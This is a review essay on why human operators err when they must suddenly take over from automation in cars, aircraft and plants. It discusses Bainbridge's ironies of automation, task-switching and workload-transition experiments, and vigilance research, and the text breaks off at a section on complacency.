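# Why People Make Errors When They Must Suddenly Take Over from Automation

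## The problem: from watching to acting in seconds

Automation does much of the work of driving cars, flying aircraft and running power stations, but most of these systems still need a person ready to take over when the machine fails or reaches a limit. When people take over, they sometimes respond late, misread the situation or overcorrect. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued about the reason for more than forty years. A popular explanation is the sudden jump in mental effort, from almost none to a great deal. There are at least four other explanations, and much of the literature does not distinguish between them.

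A driver is reading a message on her phone on a motorway. Her car has been steering itself and keeping its distance from other traffic for ten minutes. Roadworks close the lane ahead, and the car's software cannot deal with them, so a chime sounds and a takeover request, a signal to resume control, lights up on the dashboard. This is an intervention point, a moment when, by design, a person must decide or take control.

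She first has to notice the chime. Then she has to understand what it is about by finding the cones, judging how far off they are and checking whether another car is coming up in the next lane. She has to decide whether to brake or move over, and then act, with her hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal. Once she turns the wheel, the car starts moving sideways while travelling at motorway speed, and she must bring it back under stable control. A pilot whose autopilot has disconnected or a control-room worker with an alarm sounding faces the same five steps: noticing, understanding, deciding, acting and regaining stable control.

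Real drivers do not always take the steps in that order. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* reports a test on public roads in which thirty drivers each received four takeover requests, after five or six minutes of automated driving. For 38% of the requests, the driver was already looking at the road ahead. For 72%, the driver first glanced at the instrument panel, and only then moved hands and foot to the controls and switched the automation off. That glance can confirm that the automation is ending, but it does not show the driver the cones. A driver can have both hands on the wheel, and appear ready to someone timing her response, before she understands what is happening on the road.

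The driver here is the operator, the person responsible for an automated system. Kale, Rohács and Rohács (2020), in *Operators’ Load Monitoring and Management*, use the word for drivers, pilots, air traffic controllers and managers of production processes, and describe all these jobs as shifting from active control to passive monitoring. Passive monitoring means watching a system that does the work itself, in case it needs help. How closely people watch varies a good deal. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers working with automation, found that they watched actively between interventions and more loosely in quiet spells.

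Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up, and a takeover can push it from very low to very high within seconds. Drawing on earlier work in control rooms and similar settings, *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* links high workload to cognitive tunnelling (attention narrowing onto one part of a problem) and low workload to boredom, drowsiness and lapses. An operator who errs just after a takeover may therefore be affected by the low workload beforehand, the high workload of the moment, or the sudden change between the two, and the error alone is not enough to tell which.

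An operator is out of the loop when she no longer controls the system and no longer fully knows what state it is in. The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control, and people have used it loosely ever since. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan who met to define it and disagreed about what the loop was. They settled on three degrees of engagement. A driver is in the loop when she controls the car and monitors the situation, on the loop when the car drives and she monitors, and out of the loop when she does not monitor, whether she or the car is steering. By that definition, a driver who daydreams in an ordinary car is also out of the loop.

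The group described the idea that automation weakens drivers' ability to step in as “commonly suggested, but currently without concrete evidence”. Their caution is a little surprising, since they also cite experiments from around 1980 in which pilots outside the control loop detected changes more slowly and recovered less well. Those experiments, however, concerned flying rather than driving.

### Where the question came from

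In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the best-known argument that automation makes the human job harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that a designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to automate them away, but leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the rare emergencies. This led to her first irony, that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the operator.

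When a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the situation calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge reasoned that the operator should therefore have more skill and a lighter workload than average, but a long period of monitoring has reduced the operator's skill, and the emergency adds to the workload. Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be no use if they had to take over.

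Bainbridge's paper appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators, and their errors, from such systems. Strauch (2017), a former member of staff at the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation* why she thought removing operators would make matters worse. He found 1,800 scholarly works citing her by late 2016, and judged the problems still unresolved. The number of citations can mislead, though, because Bainbridge ran no experiment on takeovers. She reasoned from other people's findings and from what she knew of industrial plants, where an operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening. Applying her conclusions to a driver who has only seconds requires separate evidence.

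*Workload Transition* (Huey and Wickens, 1993) recounts that in 1988 the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory approached the National Research Council about the effects of long inactivity on tank crews. The council's committee decided that researchers already knew a fair amount about underload, or having too little to do, but less about what happens when workload then suddenly rises.

The opening chapter of the National Academies' *Workload Transition* describes an Army plan to automate some of the work in its tanks and cut the crew below four. Under Army doctrine, crews stayed with their tanks for up to 72 hours before combat, mostly monitoring radios and displays or sleeping, and the order to fight could then come abruptly. The Army wanted a review of research on how workload affects performance on later, harder tasks. It also wanted to know which parts of a crew's job were most vulnerable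 when combat began, and how tank designers could offset the losses in performance.

In the panel's definition of a transition, a team has to coordinate and communicate, and an event comes at an unexpected time after a long wait. The event may bring serious danger, more stress, and a workload that rises or changes in kind. A crew that fails under those conditions has faced surprise, danger, stress and extra work, and perhaps three days of poor sleep, so nobody could tell from the failure which of them caused it. The definition also covers hospital emergency rooms and fire crews, where there may be no automation to take over from.

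The panel had little research to review. Specialists consulted by its staff agreed that the move from underload to overload had received "little, if any, attention", and the National Academies' closing chapter, *Recommendations for Research*, describes knowledge of performance after a sudden change in workload as "sparse". Case histories suggested that performance sometimes becomes dangerously bad, but the panel did not conclude that this usually happens, because crews handle most transitions routinely and nobody notices them.

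Huey and Wickens also led a workshop on the subject in January 1993, where participants found problems with every source of data they had. According to the proceedings, the Transportation Research Board's *Human Error Caused Accidents* (1993), they thought psychological experiments were often too abstract and accident reports were too infrequent and too ambiguous about causes. Incident reports were incomplete because many incidents go unreported.

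### Five explanations for the same error

Some more recent writing sounds more certain. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* cites nine studies and describes changes in workload as "robustly associated" with a drop in vigilance, the ability to keep detecting signals. It is a separate question whether the same drop occurs when someone must stop watching and start steering. The popular claim that people fail because of the sudden increase in effort combines five explanations, each of which predicts different errors and calls for a different remedy.

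The operator may miss the signal. Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, nobody can keep an effective watch on a display where almost nothing happens, however motivated they are. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a fault as it develops, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. If missed signals are the only problem, operators will respond late or not at all, but those who notice in time will perform normally, and the remedy is a better alarm. Bainbridge recommended alarms, “if necessary even alarms on alarms”, but then asked who would notice when the alarm system wasn't working. Making operators keep a written log is a weak safeguard, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

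An operator can also hear the alarm at once and still lack a current picture of the situation. In plants under manual control, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. According to Bainbridge, they used that time to make predictions about the process and decide what they would do, as well as to take in the current readings. Someone who must step in without warning has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. The typical error would be a quick but wrong response, such as braking hard with a lorry close behind. A louder alarm would not help that driver, who needs either a display that shows the situation quickly or a role that keeps her following it throughout.

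In its strict form, the popular claim is that the change of task or effort does harm by itself, regardless of what the operator has noticed or knows. Bainbridge mentions this idea in one sentence, citing a comment by the researchers Ephrath and Young that going from monitoring to controlling takes time even when the operator controls the change. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, on partially automated cars, also treats the end of automation as a switch of attention from monitoring to controlling. If the switch itself does harm, errors should cluster just after it and then fade, and even alert, informed, practised and unhurried operators should make them. A gradual handover should help, as should keeping operators active enough beforehand to make the change smaller.

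In the laboratory experiments that the 1993 panel reviewed in the National Academies' *Strategic Task Management*, people could stop an action within 200 to 400 milliseconds of a signal, and a task they had successfully stopped did not interfere with the next one. But according to the same chapter, researchers had not studied changes from low-workload to high-workload tasks, and stress might make it harder to stop a task.

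The time budget is the time a system allows between the takeover request and the moment when the person must be in control. If it is too short, even an alert and skilled person will fail, and errors should decrease as the budget grows. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared two takeover times with manual driving in a simulator. The manual condition shows how hard the situation is in itself, and any gap between it and the automated conditions shows what automation adds. Where sensors allow it, the remedy is an earlier warning. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge argued that a reliable automatic response is necessary, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

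Skill fades more slowly than attention. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge noted that physical skills decay without use, especially the judgement of how much to do and when. If faded skill is the cause of an error, the operator should decide soundly but act clumsily, so the error should appear in the last two of the five steps. Such errors should also depend much more on how long the operator has gone without practice than on how long today's watch has lasted. The remedy is practice, either in a simulator or by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators apparently arrange this for themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the crew would otherwise switch the process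 to manual.

In a real emergency these causes can make each other worse. A missed alarm uses up time. Operators whose skills have faded make extra corrections, which add to their workload, and when the process swings they cannot easily tell whether the system is faulty or they have misjudged their own input. Surprise probably acts mostly by making people miss the signal or struggle to understand the situation, since an unexpected event is easier to overlook and takes longer to make sense of. An experiment can separate the five causes only if it changes one and holds the others constant. A study that moves people from a dull watch to a hectic emergency cannot show that the jump in effort caused their errors, because it does not hold the other causes constant. In the following sections, we consider which of the five explanations each experiment, accident and rule bears on.

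## Laboratory experiments on switching tasks and on sudden changes in workload

Psychologists study the effects of change mainly by asking people to switch between two simple tasks, or by suddenly increasing or reducing the workload within a single task. A takeover combines the two, because the operator gets a new task and a heavier workload at once. Neither kind of experiment involves automation, which is a serious limitation, but both rule out most competing explanations because participants know the tasks, expect the signals and face no danger. If a change of task or effort impairs performance by itself, these experiments should show some of that impairment.

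### What a switch costs

In 1927 the psychologist Jersild gave people lists of numbers. On some lists they added 6 to every number or subtracted 3 from every number, and on others they alternated between adding and subtracting. People generally take longer over mixed lists. Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues (2010) explain in *Control and Interference in Task Switching* that someone working through a mixed list has to keep two rules in mind instead of one, so the extra time may come from the load on memory rather than from the switching itself.

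In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, Rogers and Monsell (1995) avoided this problem by putting switches and repeats into the same sequence. A letter and a digit appeared together in one of four squares on a screen. In the upper squares, participants judged whether the digit was odd or even, and in the lower squares whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant. The position moved clockwise, so participants made two digit judgements, then two letter judgements, and so on. They kept both rules in mind throughout and had to switch between them on every second trial.

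The switch cost is the average response time on switch trials minus the average on repeat trials. Researchers also calculate it for error rates in the same way. In a hypothetical example, someone who averages 700 milliseconds on switch trials and 500 on repeat trials has a switch cost of 200 milliseconds. With simple tasks, switch costs usually range from some tens of milliseconds to a few hundred.

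Preparation reduces the switch cost. When Rogers and Monsell lengthened the pause before the next stimulus, the cost fell until the pause reached about 0.6 seconds. Much of it remained even with 1.2 seconds to prepare, although participants knew exactly what was coming, and this remainder affected only the first trial of the new task. Monsell's later review, *Task switching* (2003), describes the same general pattern and attributes the cost both to the time people need to reset themselves and to lingering traces of the old task. Some studies have found a remainder after as long as ten seconds of preparation. Researchers still disagree about what people do with the preparation time. *Advance Preparation in Task Switching* argues that people activate the coming task rather than perform a separate act of switching.

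Several variants of the experiment are more like a takeover. When tasks come in random order, each announced by a cue, people still show a switch cost, and they usually recover over several trials rather than at once. They also show it when they choose when to switch, as Ephrath and Young had said of operators taking control. Kiesel and colleagues report that when an instruction interrupts a run of trials, people slow down even if it tells them to continue the same task, an effect psychologists call a restart cost. Some of the delay after a takeover request could therefore come from the interruption, and would occur even if the driver had been steering all along.

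*Task-switch costs subsequent to cue-only trials* suggests that a driver who has only been watching still has an old task to switch away from. In three experiments, participants prepared for one task, did not perform it, and then had to do a different one. They still showed a switch cost. With only 300 milliseconds to prepare for the new task, the cost was larger than it was after a task they had completed, and it fell significantly when they had a full second. Preparing to attend to a colour or a shape was enough to produce it. Watching a road without steering also involves attending without acting, though it is far less structured than waiting for a coloured shape.

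A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in 200 milliseconds. That distance could decide the outcome of a takeover if the driver has almost no margin, but 200 milliseconds is a small part of the total if she has several seconds. A real takeover may involve a series of switches, from the phone to the instrument panel to the road to the mirror, and five of them at 200 milliseconds each would add up to a second. That sum is a guess, and probably a high one, because the driver can prepare for some of the later steps while finishing the earlier ones.

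The errors may matter more than the delay, since a wrong first movement of the wheel is worse than a slightly late one. In many switching experiments, though, people err partly because the two tasks share the same keys, so the left key might mean "even" in one task and "smaller than five" in the other. Monitoring involves few movements that a driver could confuse with steering. The experiments also leave out the slowest part of a takeover, because participants have everything they need in front of them and can answer within about a second, while a driver has to find the cones and work out where the other cars are. The strict form of the popular claim is true, since the change itself impairs performance. But an effect of this size, mostly confined to the first response, cannot explain why a driver takes several seconds to understand the situation or is still overcorrecting ten seconds later.

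### The same job at a different pace

Workload transition experiments keep the task the same and change how much of it people must do. Cox-Fuenzalida's *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance* (2007) reports one with 198 psychology students, about ten times as many participants as most of the others in this section. Each student listened to digits through earphones and pressed a key after hearing an odd, an even and another odd digit in a row, such as 7, 8, 3. A digit came every 2 seconds at low workload and every 0.8 seconds at high workload. Each three-minute trial contained ten of these sequences, among 90 digits at low workload and 225 at high workload.

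The students trained for 18 minutes and then did 18 minutes of baseline trials, half at each speed, with breaks in between. In the test they worked for 18 minutes without stopping. For 104 of them the digits were fast for nine minutes and then slow, and the other 94 had the reverse order. Cox-Fuenzalida compared each student's scores after the change with their baseline at the same speed.

Students whose work had become easier made more errors immediately and throughout the nine minutes. Students whose work had become harder did about as well as at baseline for the first six minutes, then missed more targets and responded more slowly in the third three-minute trial. This timing is the opposite of what the popular claim predicts.

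Tiredness could also explain errors that come late. The third trial after the change fell between the 15th and 18th minutes of continuous work, whereas baseline trials came in nine-minute stretches with rests in between. Cox-Fuenzalida therefore ran a follow-up with 37 students who did the same training and baseline, then worked for 18 minutes at one speed. Their scores did not change significantly, and she concluded that fatigue and boredom were unlikely to explain the main result.

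The follow-up is too small to support that conclusion. It had 18 students at the fast speed and 19 at the slow one, and with groups that small, a decline as large as those in the main study would reach statistical significance less than half the time. There was also a possible sign of fatigue at the fast speed, where average response time was 0.76 seconds at baseline and 0.70 seconds in the fourth trial, then rose to 0.82 and 0.83 seconds in the last two. This difference was not significant either, but the slowing appeared at about the same point in the session as the late errors in the main study. A large effect of fatigue now looks less likely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

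The immediate errors after a fall in workload are harder to attribute to time alone, because they began in the tenth minute. But those students had just spent nine minutes at the fast speed, and fatigue from that work could have made them do the easier task badly even if the change itself had no effect. Comparing them with a group that worked at one speed throughout cannot separate these two explanations.

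Older experiments summarised by Cox-Fuenzalida disagree about whether performance suffers after a sudden rise in workload or a sudden fall. In 1986 Matthews asked people to search displays of up to twelve strings of symbols for an arithmetic statement, such as 22 + 12 < 18, and to judge whether it was true. They did worse for up to a minute after a sudden fall in workload, but not after a sudden rise. Krulewitz, Warm and Wohl had found the opposite in 1975. Their participants watched for rare signals among repetitive events, and did worse when the events sped up and better when they slowed down.

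Krulewitz's task resembles passive monitoring more closely than Matthews's, which might make it a better guide to takeovers, but Cox-Fuenzalida's digit task also comes from research on vigilance, and she found no immediate harm after a rise in workload. Practice may account for some of the difference in results. Her students had already spent 18 minutes at the fast speed before the test, so the rise returned them to a familiar speed. She criticised two earlier experiments, from 1973 and 1980, for giving participants no training. She also thought Matthews had given too much training of the wrong kind, because his participants went through 40 minutes of the same changes he was about to test.

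The result that best fits the popular claim comes from flight-like tasks. In *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2024) reviewed 19 studies that used a computer program in which people track a moving target, watch gauges, answer radio calls and manage fuel. In one study, 16 people worked through six-minute periods at difficulty levels that the researchers had adjusted for each person. False alarms increased during the first three minutes of a high-workload period and had steadied after four. Errors that follow a rise in workload and then level off fit the claim, although these errors were responses to signals that weren't there, and three minutes is far longer than most takeovers.

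### Several tasks at once

Real operators usually have several tasks, and they can neglect some of them when workload rises. Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues (2020), in *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload*, had 21 students supervise 16 simulated drones. The main task was to watch the drones' video feeds and press a button when a target appeared. Each feed became active for ten seconds at a time, and about one active feed in five contained a target. The students also had to steer drones away from a no-fly zone, stop fuel leaks and answer chat messages, and one of these side tasks came up about every 20 seconds.

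Three to five feeds were active at once at low workload, and 13 to 16 at high workload. Each student did four 15-minute sessions. Workload stayed low throughout one session and high throughout another. In the "sudden" session, workload was low for one minute and then jumped to high for two minutes, and this cycle ran five times. In the "gradual" session, workload was low for 20 seconds and then rose steadily, with more feeds becoming active every ten seconds.

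The students did better when the workload kept changing. Averaged over the main and side tasks, they were 81.6% accurate in the busy phases after sudden rises and 82.3% after gradual ones, compared with 73% when the whole session was busy. In the quiet phases, they were 95.8% accurate in the sudden session and 92.7% in the gradual one, compared with 85.8% when the whole session was quiet. Devlin and colleagues concluded that changes in workload may help people manage their mental effort.

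A simpler possible explanation is that the students got better at the job with practice. According to the paper, every student did the two constant sessions on the first day and the two changing ones on the second. They had only five minutes of training before they started, but by the second day they had another 30 minutes of experience.

*Effects of Workload and Workload Transitions on Attention Allocation* (Moacdieh, Devlin and colleagues, 2020), the same team's paper on the students' eye movements, seems to contradict this. It describes two sessions on each day, "with the order counterbalanced across subjects", which would remove most of the advantage of practice. The two accounts are compatible if the researchers varied the order only within each day, which is how Devlin and colleagues describe randomising it.

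The differences in side-task scores look very much like the effect of practice. In both constant sessions, students took about 5 seconds to respond and were 88% to 90% accurate. In both changing sessions, they took 3.7 to 3.9 seconds and were 96% to 97% accurate. Workload had almost no effect on these figures, while the day of the session had a large effect if Devlin and colleagues' account is right. However, in the quiet phases, students responded to main-task targets no faster in the sudden session than in the constantly quiet one, and they were slower in the gradual session. This doesn't fit the practice explanation, because practice should have made them faster unless they were already about as fast as they could be.

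The improvement extended to the main task. Moacdieh and colleagues report that main-task accuracy over the whole session was 84% when the session was quiet throughout, 58% when it was busy throughout and 72% in the sudden session. Most of the targets in the sudden session would have appeared in the busy minutes, when more feeds were active, so without any benefit from change or practice, accuracy should have been roughly 61%.

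The comparison between sudden and gradual rises is more trustworthy, because both sessions took place on the same day in random order. Students did no worse after sudden rises than after gradual ones, which is evidence that suddenness itself did not harm their performance. In the main task they were slightly more accurate in the sudden session. Devlin and colleagues knew of only one earlier comparison, by Moroney, Warm and Dember in 1995, in which gradual rises led to fewer correct detections than sudden ones. It is unclear what the 1995 experiment found about transitions in general, because Devlin and colleagues cite it in one place among studies that found no effect and in another among those that found harm. Neither result suggests that spreading out a rise in workload will by itself prevent errors. A gradual handover might still help by giving the operator time to look around, but these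 experiments could hardly show that benefit because participants had little to look for.

When a session was quiet throughout, students' eyes ranged more widely over the screen and in a less orderly way, and the students were slow to deal with the side tasks. Moacdieh and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare have no need to be systematic. An operator who starts looking at a screen this way could be slow to notice a problem, although the experiment did not test the first seconds after a change in workload.

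Practice may also explain a result in *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* (Kim, House and colleagues, 2019). The 20 participants did the same kind of flight-like tasks for four minutes at low workload, four at high and four at low again, always in that order. They responded to warning lights and gauges faster in the second low-workload period than in the first, at about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds compared with 1.7 to 1.9. Kim and colleagues treat this as an after-effect of the high workload, and point out that a computer model of human thinking showed no such difference. But participants had also had eight more minutes of practice by the time the second low-workload period began.

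Their figures for the busy period are more useful. Participants had to hold a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, one of the few measures in this literature that resembles steering. Their average error rose from 47 to 77 in the first two minutes of the busy period and to 84 in the next two. Cox-Fuenzalida's students also did worse in the second half of the busy period than in the first. Most of the increase clearly came from having more to do. There was no sign of an initial shock followed by recovery, although a two-minute average could hide a brief one.

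The same workload may overload one person and barely trouble another. For *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory*, McKendrick and Harwood (2019) therefore first measured the limits of each of their 17 students. The students saw a pattern of dots for one second, waited, and then clicked where the dots had been. Each student had four levels of difficulty set to their own limits, from too easy to too hard, and did six trials at one level followed by four at another. Accuracy on those last four trials was about the same as when the level had not changed, but blood oxygenation in part of the front of the brain followed a different pattern after a change. The students may have been compensating for some extra difficulty, but McKendrick and Harwood say the nature of the effect is unclear. Each trial also began with eight seconds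 of blank screen, so students had plenty of time to settle after a change.

### Experienced controllers

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student doing an unfamiliar task. NASA researchers recruited eight retired air traffic controllers, each with at least 22 years' experience, and gave them simulated traffic heading for Phoenix. *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, by Edwards, Gabets and colleagues, reports the sessions in which the controllers did most of the work by hand. Each 90-minute session had three steady 20-minute periods, either busy, quiet, busy or quiet, busy, quiet. Traffic built up or fell away over ten minutes between them.

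The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes, and their ratings depended on what had come before. They rated the first quiet period at 2.8 on average, and an equally quiet one after a busy period at 3.3. They rated a busy period at 4.1 when it followed a quiet one, and at 3.7 when a session began with the same amount of traffic.

The controllers' performance did not clearly suffer. They had to deliver each arriving aircraft to a point in the sky within 30 seconds of its scheduled time. In the sessions that began busy, average delay fell from 14 seconds to 8, and in the final busy period aircraft were arriving about 2 seconds early. In the sessions that began quiet, average delay fell from 10 seconds to 7.5, but this change was not significant. In both kinds of session, results became more variable in the last period.

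However, a second report on the same study, Edwards, Martin and colleagues' *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control* (2017), describes accuracy getting worse in the final quiet period. The two reports probably differ because they average delays differently. If early aircraft count as negative delays, they cancel out late ones, and the average can look excellent even when individual aircraft are early or late. The researchers acknowledge that fatigue could explain a decline late in a 90-minute session. The conflicts they built into the traffic could also explain it, since controllers seem to have let their timing slip while they kept aircraft apart.

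The second report also covers sessions in which software detected and resolved conflicts, leaving the controllers to manage arrival times and watch the automation. About 90% of aircraft met their arrival times with or without the software. When traffic rose again after a quiet period mid-session, workload ratings averaged 4.0 with the software and 3.9 without it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that controllers who had been doing less had to work harder to regain their understanding of the traffic. That would be a loss of situation awareness rather than an effect of the rise in workload, but a difference of 0.1 points among eight people is very weak evidence for it.

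The researchers chose to measure punctuality because controllers under pressure sacrifice efficiency to protect safety. This makes the study more sensitive to small effects, but the results provide little evidence about dangerous errors.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a change in workload might affect performance. They originally developed most of these theories to explain why people did worse when their work got easier, whereas a takeover makes work harder.

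| Explanation | After a rise in workload | After a fall in workload |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched expectations: people don't realise how hard the task now is | Little harm, because they notice that they can't keep up and adjust | More errors until they notice that the work has eased; a warning should help |
| Strategic persistence: people carry on with the approach that suited the earlier workload | Missed signals at first, if they keep to a slow pace | Responses to signals that aren't there, because they are still rushing |
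| Resource depletion: hard work uses up a limited mental capacity | No harm just after an easy period, then more errors as the hard work continues | Errors at first, then recovery |
| Effort regulation: people judge how much effort the task needs | Good performance if they judge correctly, errors if they try too little or the task is beyond them | Good performance if they judge correctly, errors if they relax too much |

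In 1973, after an experiment in which a listening task grew harder and easier in cycles, Cumming and Croft proposed that people did worse as the task got easier because their expectations no longer matched it. They thought people had learned to tolerate errors at the peak and then failed to notice that the task was getting easier. Goldberg and Stewart tested this in 1980 by showing people which way the pace was changing. Characters appeared further to the right of the screen as the pace rose, and moved back to the left as it fell. People still did worse as the pace fell, so not knowing about the change can't have been the main problem.

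Goldberg and Stewart blamed an overloaded short-term memory that took time to clear. Matthews then found the same decline with a task that hardly used short-term memory and had a blank screen for several seconds between displays, so he suggested strategic persistence instead. Cox-Fuenzalida tried to test his idea by counting two types of error. People who are still rushing should press the key when there is no target, while people who are depleted should miss targets. Her students made more of both errors after their workload fell. She thought depletion was more likely, and suggested that some of the apparent false alarms were correct responses that came too late for the computer to count. She could not check this with her equipment, so it is still unclear which explanation is right.

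Her results after a rise in workload better support depletion, since an easy period followed by hard work should produce the late errors she found. But if depletion is the explanation, those errors came from the high workload rather than the change. Students who worked at the fast speed from the beginning should then have tired at least as soon, yet they showed no significant decline in her follow-up. Either the follow-up was too small to detect a decline, which seems likely, or depletion is also wrong.

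Effort regulation is hard to test because it can explain almost any performance after a change by whether people judged the task correctly. Devlin and colleagues took their students' improvement as support for it, but practice also explains that improvement. They also list Cox-Fuenzalida's experiment as support, although she explained her findings mainly by depletion. To separate the theories, an experimenter would need to measure how people judged the task independently of how well they did it. According to Devlin and colleagues, Ungar and colleagues found in 2005 that depletion fitted the results when the main task was hard and effort regulation fitted them when it was easy, so both processes may well operate.

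The version of effort regulation most relevant to takeovers is probably the one in which people try too little. An operator who has had an easy hour may underestimate what the next minute requires. Young and Stanton (2002) proposed a related idea, that attentional capacity shrinks when there is little to do, leaving people less able to handle a sudden rise in workload. This would be close to the mechanism that the popular claim requires. However, neither a quiet minute in front of a few video feeds nor 20 minutes of light air traffic is a fair test of it.

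### How far this is from a takeover

The participants in most of these experiments could anticipate the change. Devlin's students went through the same cycle five times in a session, and Kim's worked through three periods in the same order in each of four sessions. The NASA controllers' workload ratings began to rise slightly before the traffic did. Surprise was therefore almost absent, though it may be a large part of what goes wrong in an aircraft or a car.

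The quiet periods were also short and still fairly busy. They lasted from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, compared with up to three days for the Army's tank crews. Even at low workload, Cox-Fuenzalida's students had to deal with a digit every two seconds, and Devlin's had a few video feeds to search and a side task about every 20 seconds. Nobody had time to fall out of the loop or to get worse at detecting rare signals, as people do on a long watch. When the workload rose, participants did more of what they were already doing, with their hands already on the controls, whereas a driver taking over has to begin a task she wasn't doing at all.

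Most of the workload experiments also measure performance too coarsely to detect a brief disruption. Kim and colleagues averaged over two minutes, as did Devlin and colleagues in the busy phases. Cox-Fuenzalida averaged over three minutes, with one target every 18 seconds. If her students had been unable to respond for the first ten seconds after the digits sped up, about half would have seen no target in that time, and the rest would typically have missed one out of ten.

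## Experiments comparing passive monitoring with manual control

Participants in the experiments on switching and changing workload were always performing a task. Other researchers have had people watch a machine do the work for a while, then made it fail and compared them with people who had done more of the work themselves. This design more closely resembles a takeover, but it doesn't rule out competing explanations that simpler tasks exclude.

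### Rare signals and long watches

In the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more and more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Mackworth devised a laboratory version of the task called the clock test, in which people watched a pointer step around a blank dial and reported an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the chapter on monitoring in the National Research Council's 1993 report on tank crews, says that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the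 loss in the first 15.

Bainbridge stated that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour, but these figures show a milder decline. Missing an extra tenth of the submarines matters a great deal in a war, but the observer still keeps most of their ability to detect them.

Some of the loss may occur because observers become less willing to report signals, even though they can still tell them from other events equally well. Signal detection theory measures this ability separately from willingness to report. The ability is written d′ and equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of signals detected, F is the proportion of other events reported by mistake, and z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. For example, an observer might begin by detecting 90% of signals and wrongly reporting 10% of other events, and an hour later detect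 80% and wrongly report 4%. The observer now misses twice as many signals, but d′ is about 2.6 both times, so the misses increased because the observer became more cautious about reporting.

According to the chapter, many studies have found this pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. A real fall in d′ seems to occur only in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the observer has to hold something in memory. Someone watching reliable automation has good reason to expect nothing to happen, so growing more reluctant to report a fault would be a reasonable response to experience, but it would be dangerous when a fault did occur.

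The effect of having many things to watch, as operators usually do, is less clear. In 1963 Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout. A control-room worker may therefore overlook a fault in the first ten minutes of a shift about as easily as in the third hour. Practice also helped in a study by Fisk and Schneider, who trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic. These people then kept up their performance for the whole watch.

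People detect signals better when the signals are strong, last longer (up to about four seconds) and can be both seen and heard. A takeover request has all these properties, so the vigilance decrement can explain very little of what goes wrong after a car sounds a chime and lights up the dashboard. It is a much better explanation for failures that trigger no alert, such as a steering system losing track of the lane markings.

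### Whether monitoring is restful or tiring

The popular claim about takeovers assumes that monitoring is easy, so that effort jumps when the person takes control. Researchers disagree about this assumption.

According to Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory, attention shrinks when there is little to do. Mark Young explains in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation and mental workload* that this happens when demands are very low but not zero. Nobody notices, because the remaining capacity is enough for the easy task. Suppose a driver normally has 100 units of attention and an emergency takes 80. She would cope if she had been driving manually, but if an hour of monitoring has reduced her capacity to 60, the same emergency overloads her. The same demand should therefore be harder to handle after an easy period.

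Young also cites contrary work by Warm and colleagues from 1996, which suggests that monitoring creates a high workload for anyone who does it conscientiously. He imagines a driver trying out her new car's autopilot. She has to keep her hands on the wheel, watch both the road and the autopilot, and guess from one small icon what the autopilot will do next. She finds this harder than driving manually. She could make it easier by paying less attention, but then she would do worse when she had to take over.

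Both views may therefore be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. That could explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found that some studies before their meta-analysis reported less than ideal workload under partial automation, while others reported about the same workload as in manual driving. An average across attentive and inattentive drivers would not describe either group well. The difference matters for the popular claim because an attentive monitor who is already working hard has no great jump in effort to make. If she still performs badly after taking over, something else is responsible.

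*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) shows how difficult it is to separate the two views. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator followed a flight path, watched five lights and four gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. In some trials the computer handled the targets completely, while in others it found and identified them but the pilot released the weapon. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster when they released the weapon themselves, even though this gave them slightly more to do.

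Hancock had expected full automation to strain the pilots, because they were responsible for a process they could check but not control. Shrinking capacity would also explain the slower responses. Hancock also told the pilots before the fully automated trial that he would ask them afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and keeping count may have slowed them down.

### Complacency

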